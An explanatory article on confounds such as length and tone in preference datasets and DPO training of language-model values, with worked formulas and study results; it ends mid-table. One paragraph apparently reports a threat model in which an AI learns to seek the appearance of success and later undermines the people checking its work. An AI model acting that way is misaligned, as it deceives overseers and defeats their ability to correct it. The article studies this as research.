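# Diversity and confounds in contrastive preference datasets used to train AI values

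## What is a contrastive preference dataset, and how does a model learn from it?

A contrastive preference dataset is a collection of text for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training on the pairs makes a model more likely to write text like the chosen responses and less likely to write text like the rejected ones. Developers use such data to improve the general quality of answers and to instil values such as honesty or an unwillingness to help with violence. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models that developers turn to preferences where no answer is simply correct. For example, a program can't check which of two replies is kinder the way it can check a sum.

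One pair of this kind comes from a test set that researchers wrote by hand. A user asks how the US presidential election works. In the first response, which is two short sentences long, the assistant apologises, admits that it does not know, and suggests Google. In the second, it opens with "Sure!", claims to draw on a government website, and explains the Electoral College at some length. The second response reads well, but it gives the number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as 250, when the correct figures are 538 and 270. The researchers labelled the short response as better because it is honest.

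A model trained on a thousand pairs like this might learn to admit ignorance. It might also learn to keep answers short, apologise, sound less cheerful or send people to a search engine, since any of these habits would fit the labels just as well. The intended difference, which is the one the makers of the data want the model to learn, is between honesty and misleading confidence. Length and tone are surface features, meaning properties of a response's wording or form. A surface feature becomes a confound when it correlates with the label across the dataset, so that a model can learn it in place of the intended difference.

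Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their scoring models rated the misleading answer in this pair well above the honest one. They suspect this happened because the human-written falsehood was unlike the model-written text on which those models had trained. The pair cannot show whether length, confidence or apparent helpfulness caused the error, because all three favour the same response. A counterfactual pair could show this, because it consists of two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, such as the same explanation with right numbers and with wrong ones. A tie provides the opposite check. It consists of two equally good responses, such as a long and a short correct answer, which should receive about the same score.

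Rejected responses also fail in different ways, called failure types. This one confidently states something false, while others flatter the user, refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one.

### How people and models make the pairs

The most direct way to collect preferences is to ask people. For the dataset now known as HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between two possible responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task, who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, picked the more harmful one, so the other is the better of the two. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

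The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though they did tell them that lying isn't helpful. At one point, about twenty workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of labels, where chance agreement would be 50%, and workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The interface also recorded how strongly a worker preferred one response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The data therefore treats a modest preference based on style the same as a strong preference based on honesty.

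A second method uses a model as the judge. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) sampled two responses to a harmful prompt and asked a model which better fitted a principle from a short written list, or constitution. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used scores instead. For each of 63,967 instructions, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, then asked GPT-4 to rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The usual way to convert this data into pairs, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), is to label the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. The rejected answer may therefore be very bad or nearly as good as the chosen one, and the label does not record which of the four qualities made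 the difference.

Cui and colleagues recognised the danger of confounds early and deliberately mixed model families and sizes, so that one family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. This does not guarantee a contrast in values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ more in verbosity, tone or writing style than in the stances they express. They call the difference in values or stances between chosen and rejected responses the value gap. Model judges are still common. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses one to label its pairs because of cost and scale, but does not claim that the judge fully replaces human judgement.

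The third method labels each response according to the prompt that produced it, before anyone reads the response. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave the same model two versions of a prompt, one asking for a harmless reply and one for a harmful reply, and labelled the output of the first as chosen. In one of their examples, a user wants to make an insulting claim about somebody. The chosen response calls this a bad idea and warns of the consequences, while the rejected one encourages the user. When the researchers instead sampled two responses from one ordinary prompt, both went along with the plan. A model acting as judge still scored one slightly higher (0.577 to 0.422), but a label based on such a small difference is mostly noise.

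Yang and colleagues say the prompts should make the responses differ in the intended quality, but should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible to avoid unrelated differences. The method's advantage depended on the model that produced the data. Human raters compared assistants trained on these pairs with assistants trained on a model's judgements, using paired scores that add up to 9. For harmlessness, the assistants trained on the pairs scored higher by 5.62 to 3.38 when a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, but only by 4.71 to 4.29 with a 30-billion-parameter model. The larger model was plausibly a better judge, which would have left less noise for the method to remove.

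Later projects write pairs that target a much wider range of values. Bhatia and colleagues instructed one model to argue for a position and then against it, on 9,453 prompts. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) took the chosen responses from a teacher model that was given a constitution to follow, and the rejected ones from the smaller model being trained, which had no such instructions. The chosen and rejected responses therefore differ in provenance, meaning who or what wrote them and under which instructions. Any habit of the teacher's prose that the smaller model lacks will be associated with the chosen label, even if it is unrelated to character.

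*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts common datasets by whether both responses come from the same source and by whether a scoring model or a fixed rule assigns the label. Companies disclose less about the mix of data they use. But when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write responses in line with its values and to rank possible responses, and that this material can be used to train later versions.

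### From pairs to a trained model

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, the loss, which is the number that training reduces, is

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y. Only good examples enter the formula, so it has no term that explicitly lowers the probability of bad ones. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that demonstrations of desired behaviour were often not enough for Claude, and that teaching it to explain why some actions were better than others worked better.

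A reward model uses both sides of the pair. It gives each response a score r(x, y), and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the two scores into the probability that the chosen response y⁺ beats the rejected response y⁻:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between the scores is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means a probability of about 0.88. Training minimises −log σ(margin) over the dataset, which widens the margin most where the reward model has the order wrong. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on their difference. Lambert points out that this one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length.

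Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Since the scores are only reliable for text similar to what the reward model has seen, developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model π₀, a copy of the language model from before preference training:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

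KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The setting β controls how strongly training penalizes that difference.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. The ideal solution to the problem above has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the score through the language model's own probabilities:

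r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

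For example, let β be 0.1, the value that Bhatia and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues both used. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. Compared with before training, the model is now about 7.4 times as likely to produce the chosen response and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss has fallen to 0.474.

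The next update again raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its strength is proportional to σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.378. So as training goes on, pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less, and pairs that it orders wrongly count for more.

None of these formulas represents the reason for a label. The label only determines which response is y⁺ and which is y⁻. In the election example, a DPO update would favour the whole of the short response, including the apology, the brevity and the tip about Google as well as the admission of ignorance. Because of this, Bhatia and colleagues could train on their pairs for and against a position once with the supporting response as chosen and once with the labels reversed, without changing the loss.

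### How researchers measure a model's values

To find out whether such training has changed a model's values, researchers in this literature count the stances the model takes and the choices it makes on questions that call for judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, rather than factual questions, such as what the current rate of immigration is.

Bhatia and colleagues compiled 550 questions of judgement on 11 topics, including abortion and the death penalty, and had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They define a model's value on a topic as these three probabilities, each averaged over all its answers on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and found 92% agreement. The neutral category is rough, however. The team applied a similar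 classification to WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that of 500 neutral entries they examined, 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced discussion.

Other tests make a model choose between two options. Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which, and had a second model guess the trait from the reply. From 25,000 such replies, they computed Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, for about 150 traits. They did this rather than ask models to describe themselves because earlier work had found that self-descriptions only weakly match people's impressions of a model. The method does detect the effects of training, since the average rank correlation between three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after all three received the same character training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*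 (2026) uses moral dilemmas with two options and converts the choices into Elo scores on 16 value axes.

A model's choices still don't establish its motives. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models chose between two cheeses, or between an American and a non-American company, and then explained the choice. One model cited its constitution and another cited outcomes for America, in each case the motive its training had supplied. Counting the choices would not have revealed that difference.

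## Why can a surface feature be learned in place of a value?

A language model has billions of parameters, so nobody can work out on paper how one DPO update changes which responses it favours. Researchers therefore study a model simple enough to solve. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a list of numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight. A response's score is the sum of each feature times its weight, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. This is called a log-linear model because the logarithm of the probability changes linearly with each feature.

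The features are either core or spurious. Core features, such as honesty, make a response better or worse. Spurious features, such as length, correlate with the labels in the training data without making a response better. (The name "core" comes from a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026); the earlier paper calls these features causal.) The analysis assumes that changing only the spurious features of a response would not change which response people prefer.

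With one core feature, "value", and one spurious feature, "length", the DPO loss for a pair becomes

loss = −log σ( β · (a·v + b·s) )

Here v is the value of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and s is the same difference for length. The weights a and b both start at 0 and measure how far training has moved the model from its reference. Only these differences enter the formula, so if both responses are equally dishonest, v is 0 and the model learns nothing about honesty from the pair, however dishonest they are.

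A real language model can also change in ways that this simple model leaves out, for instance in what it believes. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the team's post for a wider audience, acknowledges this. It defends the simple model on the grounds that a short round of preference training may mostly reweight features that the language model already represents.

### When value and length always go together

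Suppose that in every training pair the chosen response is better by 1 unit of value and longer by 3 units, where a unit of length might be 50 words. To keep the numbers simple, let β be 1. The margin on every training pair is then a + 3b, and very different weights produce the same margin:

| Weight on value (a) | Weight on length (b) | Margin on the training pairs | Margin when the better response is shorter by 3 |
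|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 6 | −4.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| −3 | 3 | 6 | −12 |

All five models have the same training loss, though the first ranks responses only by value, the fourth ranks them only by length, and the last ranks worse responses higher. A test set with the same pattern as the training data could not distinguish them either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that, for reward models in general, many scoring functions fit the same preference data however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

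Each preference pair changes the two weights in proportion to its differences in value and length, which here are 1 and 3, so a model that starts with both weights at zero always gives length three times the weight of value. This model, shown in the third row of the table, ranks a better but shorter response below a worse but longer one.

The ratio of 3 depends on the units. If a unit of length were 150 words instead of 50, the difference in length would be 1 and the two weights would grow equally fast. A neural network has no such units, but its internal features vary by different amounts between responses, and the weight on a feature that varies more likewise grows faster.

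### What the first step of training favours

Real datasets are rarely this uniform. Suppose the chosen response is still always better by 1, but is longer by 3 in only a share q of the pairs and shorter by 3 in the rest. Value predicts every label, while length predicts only some, so one might expect the model to readily learn value rather than length.

At the start every pair pushes with the same strength, so the first update is proportional to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. For value the average is 1. For length it is

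3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3

Now take a test pair whose better response is shorter by 3. After the first step, its margin is proportional to

1 − 3 · (6q − 3) = 10 − 18q

The margin is positive only if q is below 5/9, or about 56%. When q is 60%, the margin is proportional to −0.8, so the model prefers the worse response. It also gets 40% of its training pairs wrong, because those pairs have the same form as the test pair.

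Such a slight imbalance is enough because the length difference affects the score twice. A larger difference makes the length weight grow faster, and the score then multiplies that weight by the difference. For a length difference of L, the threshold is 1/2 + 1/(2L²), which is 62.5% for a difference of 2 and 52% for a difference of 5.

This calculation describes only the first step. After that, each wrongly ranked pair affects the weights more than a correctly ranked one, and the wrongly ranked pairs here are those whose better response is shorter. They reduce the length weight while the value weight keeps growing. With q at 90%, the length weight that minimises the loss falls from 0.73 when the value weight is 0 to 0.37 when the value weight is very large. The model starts to rank these pairs correctly once its value weight passes about 1.4.

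Enough further training can therefore repair the early mistake, provided that both kinds of pair are present. If q is 100%, no pair lowers the length weight. Moya and colleagues observed a similar course in a simulation where the core and spurious features were correlated but the labels depended only on the core features. The spurious weights rose above the level that their theory predicts, then fell gradually, but were still above it after 15,000 steps.

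### Are surface features easier to learn?

The same competition appears in image recognition, where networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a standard image classifier, ResNet50, to tell water birds from land birds using Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which most birds appear against a matching background. Every few rounds of training, they showed the network whole pictures of land birds on land, then only the birds, then only the backgrounds. Its response to the backgrounds levelled off much sooner than its response to the birds.

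They also proved a condition under which this happens in an idealised network whose training behaves almost like that of a linear model. If α is the share of pictures with a matching background, the background dominates early training whenever

(strength of background) · (2α − 1) > (strength of bird)

This is another form of the condition from the length example. The strength of length is the square of its difference. If that is 9 and the strength of value is 1, the inequality holds exactly when the share is above 5/9. During this early period, the network on average gets the pictures with a matching background right and the others wrong.

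Fazla and Hashemi describe a problem with selecting training data by difficulty. Early in training, a picture's loss mostly reflects whether its background is the usual one, so common measures of difficulty rate an ordinary bird in an unusual place as a hard example. If preference data behave in the same way, a developer who discards high-loss pairs as probable labelling errors would remove the pairs that could correct a model's bias toward longer responses.

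All of this evidence comes from an image classifier and a mathematical idealisation, not from a language model learning from preference pairs. The theorem also leaves "strength" undefined, so it can't predict whether a model will learn length instead of honesty. Length is plausibly easier to learn, since judging honesty requires some knowledge of the facts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* notes that reward models exploit verbosity, an agreeable tone and flattery when these correlate with people's labels, but this doesn't show which features the models learned first.

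### Two ways for the length weight to last

The early drift would matter less if enough training always removed it, so Moya and colleagues ask where training converges. They assume that margins stay small enough for a straight line to approximate the curve σ. The strength of each pair's influence on training is then roughly 1/2 − margin/4, which reaches zero at a margin of 2. In effect, training moves every pair's margin toward 2, regardless of the size of its value gap.

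With a single core feature and a single spurious one, their formula for the final length weight reduces to

b = (2/β) · ( E[v²]·E[s] − E[v·s]·E[v] ) / ( E[v²]·E[s²] − E[v·s]² )

where E[ ] means the average over all pairs. The first term in the numerator comes from the mean difference in length, E[s]. If chosen responses are longer on average, this term pushes the length weight up, and it does so from the first step. The second term comes from E[v·s], which measures whether length differences go along with value differences from pair to pair. The paper calls this leakage, because weight that belongs to the core feature ends up on the spurious one.

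Leakage can occur even when chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. For example, a dataset might contain two kinds of pair in equal numbers. In the first kind, the rejected response is a curt insult, and the chosen one is better by 3 units and longer by 1. In the second, the rejected response is long, mild flattery, and the chosen one is better by 1 unit and shorter by 1. The mean difference in length is 0, while E[v] = 2, E[v²] = 5, E[s²] = 1 and E[v·s] = 1. The formula gives a length weight of −1/β, and the matching formula for value gives +1/β.

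The model has thus learned to prefer short responses, and it gives a unit of brevity as much weight as a unit of value. It would reject a response that is better by half a unit because it is longer by one. The weight on length is negative, so length has not inherited a positive weight from value, as the word "leakage" might suggest. Value alone would give the insult pairs three times the margin of the flattery pairs. The preference for brevity lowers the margin on the insult pairs and raises it on the flattery pairs until both equal 2.

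Longer training does not fix this problem. Under both the exact and the approximate DPO loss, the flattery pairs have the smaller margin and push the model harder, always towards shorter responses. Balancing the average length of the chosen and rejected responses would not help either. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) presents a method that cancels the average difference in style by adding pairs with the opposite bias, but notes that this does not remove leakage. A developer who compares only the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses would not notice the problem.

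The two terms can also cancel each other, as in the earlier example, where every value gap is 1 and both terms equal 6q − 3. This is why the length weight in that example fades compared with the value weight. But variation in the value gap can easily break the cancellation. Suppose q is 90% and the value gap is 0.5 in half of the pairs and 1.5 in the other half, regardless of length. At the resting point of the approximation, length then has almost a fifth of the weight of value, so a response that is better by 0.5 but shorter by 3 narrowly loses.

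A more important exception occurs when people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with value as its only input. They then make many mistakes on pairs with a small value gap and few on pairs with a large one. In this case, the expected DPO loss is lowest at the weights that produced the labels, which put zero weight on length. Moya and colleagues therefore claim only that spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero except in cases of exact cancellation like this one.

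Datasets that target values often depart from this ideal. When a developer labels responses according to the prompts that produced them, a pair whose responses barely differ in the target value gets the same confident label as a pair whose responses differ greatly. When people label the responses, some may simply like long answers.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Every quantity in the formula is an average over the source of the pairs, so a larger sample from that source estimates the averages more precisely but doesn't change them. Moya and colleagues make this exact by splitting a trained model's shortfall on new data into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows. The other comes from the weights that training would reach with unlimited data, so more data from the same source can't remove it.

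The model's weight on length does no harm as long as length and value keep the relationship they had in training. If longer responses stop being better on average, the weight only adds noise to the model's choices, and if they become worse, it pushes the model towards the worse response.

To test this outside the log-linear model, the team trained a small neural network on preference pairs, then tested it on pairs in which the correlation between quality and the spurious features was reversed. The team's post reports that accuracy on the reversed pairs stayed at around 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. However, the design strongly favored learning the shortcut. The noise setting was 1.0 for the core features and only 0.15 for one of the spurious ones, so that spurious feature tracked quality more closely in the training data.

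A language model did better in a similar test. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and the lobby's size had a 0.99 correlation with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. Since 64% is above chance, the model had learned something about the features that mattered as well as the ones that did not. The spurious features were facts about hotels, though, which are quite different from the length or tone of a reply.

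The post also describes a case that directly concerns values. During training, the best way for an AI system to appear successful is usually to be helpful and honest, so a system could learn to pursue appearing successful instead. If it later becomes able to undermine the people who check its work, it can appear successful without being honest. More training pairs from the earlier period would not prevent this, because in those pairs being honest and appearing successful still go together.

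What could help is data of a different make-up, such as ties, which Moya and colleagues propose as a remedy.

### Preference pairs as observational data

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the same difficulty as a question of cause and effect. In an experiment on what people prefer, a researcher would vary honesty and length independently. A typical preference dataset instead records judgements of whatever responses the models happened to write, so its data are observational, like the medical records of patients who chose their own treatment.

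The developer wants to know what people would prefer in pairs that nobody has judged, such as which response a person would have preferred if the honest one had been shorter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a standard framework from medicine and statistics, in which each person has a potential answer for every possible pair. The dataset contains only the answers for the pairs that people saw, so a reward model has to predict the rest.

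No dataset can cover every possible text, so one approach is to assume that a limited number of hidden features, such as correctness, tone and length, determine how people judge a response. A reward model can then apply what it learned from one text to another with the same features. This works only if every combination of the features has some chance of appearing in the data, a condition called latent positivity. If two features are perfectly correlated, nobody can separate their effects.

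In the length example, the condition fails when q is 100%, because no pair has a better response that is shorter. At 99% it holds, but only one pair in a hundred provides the information needed to separate value from length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that such strong correlations make estimates inefficient, so reliable results need a lot of data. This is consistent with the result about unlimited data. More pairs from the same source make it easier to estimate the separate effects of value and length, as long as every combination occurs, but the weights that minimise DPO's average loss may still include a preference about length, as the leakage example shows.

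Some combinations of features are rare even in carefully collected data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers that are both complete and concise, which are uncommon because complete answers usually need more words. Formal replies likewise tend to be about professional topics. In the question about the US presidential election, separating honesty from length and tone would require long, cheerful admissions of ignorance and short, apologetic falsehoods, which language models seldom write unless asked.

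Raters can cause a related problem. Suppose doctors ask a chatbot about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them because they are doctors. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to favour jargon for everyone. The doctors' expertise is a confounder in the strict sense used in causal inference, because it influences both which responses they see and how they judge them. This can happen whenever the same people write the prompts and rate the answers, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between raters' expertise and the responses they judge, although doctors and other people would still differ in their preferences.

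The causal view also casts doubt on the division into core and spurious features, because the effect of length on quality depends on the task. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so a model that had learned to ignore length completely would misjudge summaries. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data alone cannot fully establish which features cause quality and which merely accompany it. Someone has to decide on other grounds whether the label should reward a difference in length for a given kind of prompt.

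## Does the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

In the log-linear model, only the difference between the two responses enters the loss, so making the chosen response one unit better has the same effect as making the rejected response one unit worse. Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In one, the quality of the chosen response mattered far more than that of the rejected one. In another, a model improved by training on pairs in which even the chosen response was no better than what it could already write.

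### Varying one side at a time

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, held one response in each pair fixed and varied the other. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The prompts came from UltraFeedback (41,633 after filtering) and Open Assistant 2 (4,603). For each prompt, they gathered five responses and used a reward model's scores to label them best, high, medium, low and worst.

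One of their measures was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of another model. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for the judge's liking for long answers. Another was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions and so comes closer to measuring a value. For UltraFeedback, the results were:

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
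|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised the score by only 2.9 points, even though it changed the average reward more (5.3 points, against 4.0 for the chosen response).

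A further experiment separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. With the gap at about 3.5, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.7 points. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses and changed only the rejected ones, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

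Much of this contrast depends on AlpacaEval, however. With UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response raised the average score on the other four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and truthfulness (TruthfulQA), by 2.9 points, and worsening the rejected one raised it by 2.2. The gap was larger with Open Assistant 2, at 2.4 points against 0.3. On TruthfulQA, choosing high-quality responses over the worst ones even gave a higher score (61.3) than choosing the best responses over high-quality ones (58.7).

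Pan and colleagues also work out where DPO would end up with unlimited data. They assume that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other, and that the model can give each response any probability. The result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ( p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

Here p⁺ is a response's frequency among the chosen responses, and p⁻ is its frequency among the rejected ones. The formula gives both sides equal weight, since doubling p⁺ has the same effect as halving p⁻. Pan and colleagues argue that the rejected side often matters less because many changes to it affect only responses that are rare among the chosen ones. For example, if a dataset contrasts honest answers with lies, replacing crude lies with subtle ones doesn't change p⁺/p⁻ for the honest answers.

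But the formula treats every response as a separate item, while a neural network generalises from features that responses share. If the subtle lies are also longer than the crude ones, the model may learn to keep its honest answers short. So the quality of the rejected responses can have little effect on a benchmark score even when their other properties, such as length, affect what the model learns.

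### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

The chosen response matters most in a special case that Pan and colleagues analyse, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained keeps writing new rejected ones. When β is small, the margins stay near 0, so every pair has a weight of about one half. Training then pushes down the probability of whatever the model currently writes, in proportion to how often the model writes it. These pushes cancel out on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all fall at once. That leaves the push towards the chosen responses, as in SFT, plus a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model.

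The experimental results were roughly consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and 58.0 on TruthfulQA, while SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8 and 57.1. DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across both datasets.

The cancellation happens only when the rejected response is the model's own current output. Ordinary DPO with the same chosen responses, but with the worst responses as the rejected ones, scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, about four points higher. The model apparently learned something about truthfulness from those rejected responses that it did not learn from the chosen ones alone.

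### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that the difference in quality within a pair can be enough to improve a model, even if neither response is better than what the model already writes. Its simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response before further training, and SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. When the labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed, at 6.1.

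The model had learned to write far more headings than any example in its training data contained. Training could presumably exaggerate an unintended surface feature, such as length, in the same way.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also used. For about 265,000 prompts, Geng and colleagues took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a still smaller one, without using a judge to compare them. When the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the trained model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which relies on much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. Even chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which averages 45.8, raised the score to 59.3 when paired with rejected responses from a 0.5B model.

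The 3B model is "weak" only on average. It scored 63.1 on a set of hard mathematics problems, twice the 31.2 of the model that learned from it. A stricter test removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average of the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. This result still supports the idea, but the 0.6-point gain is a tenth of that in the main experiment.

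### Why a weak pair can point in the right direction

To explain these results, Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a simple method for sorting examples into two classes. Each model is an arrow in a high-dimensional space, and the closer it points to the direction of the correct arrow, the more accurate the model is. A student model learns to prefer one teacher model's labels over those of a less accurate teacher.

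When the two teachers agree on an example, their labels cancel and the student learns nothing from it. Averaged over all examples, the student moves in the direction

θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the arrow of the better teacher and θ_r that of the worse one, both scaled to length 1. Let α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between these arrows and the correct one. The part of the movement that goes in the correct direction is then α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however poor both are.

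The rest of the movement consists of the teachers' errors. It does harm when it reinforces errors that the student already makes. With α₀ as the cosine for the student, further training helps at first if

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap of the student's errors with θ_c − θ_r)

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. For example, if a student is right 80% of the time and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve the student. Training has to stop in time, because the teachers' errors eventually outweigh the gain.

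A confound violates the assumption that errors point in random directions. If the better teacher also flatters more, and the student already tends to flatter, the overlap between the teachers' difference and the student's tendency may be large. But a fault that both teachers share equally cancels in the subtraction, so a model can learn from a flawed chosen response without learning the flaw.

### What each study held constant

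Both teams trained the same model, so the starting point cannot explain why their conclusions differ. Much of their evidence agrees. Training on Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs, low over worst, still doubled the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8. Geng and colleagues found that the rejected response only has to be bad enough. They built 21 datasets from seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The benchmark average rose with the gap in ratings up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model helped less than expected from the gap, so very weak chosen responses limit the gain.

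The disagreement is about chosen responses that are better than the trained model's own. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit from improving them, but Pan and colleagues saw scores continue to rise. For each model that wrote chosen responses, Geng and colleagues reported the result with whichever rejected responses worked best. Pan and colleagues instead kept the worst responses as the rejected ones, so the gap between chosen and rejected responses in that series widened from 3.6 to 7.6 as the chosen responses improved. Their experiment with swapped rejected responses suggests that the wider gap explains only a small part of the gain.

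The benchmarks probably explain more. Most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks have checkable answers, whereas Pan and colleagues' largest effect was on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the whole answer. The reward model that selected Pan and colleagues' best responses may also favor some of the same styles as that judge, though neither team tested this. The two sets of results are compatible if a pair needs a clear difference between its responses and a chosen response near the trained model's level, and if improving the chosen response further mostly affects qualities that a judge rewards.

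### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO pushes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in opposite directions with equal strength. But the chosen response's log-probability can't rise above 0, while the rejected response's can fall without limit. The loss can therefore approach zero as the rejected response's probability does, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely.

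In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The table applies two possible changes to this example, with β set to 0.1. The last column is for Bounded-DPO, their proposed remedy.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
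| Before training | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Chosen response doubles | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
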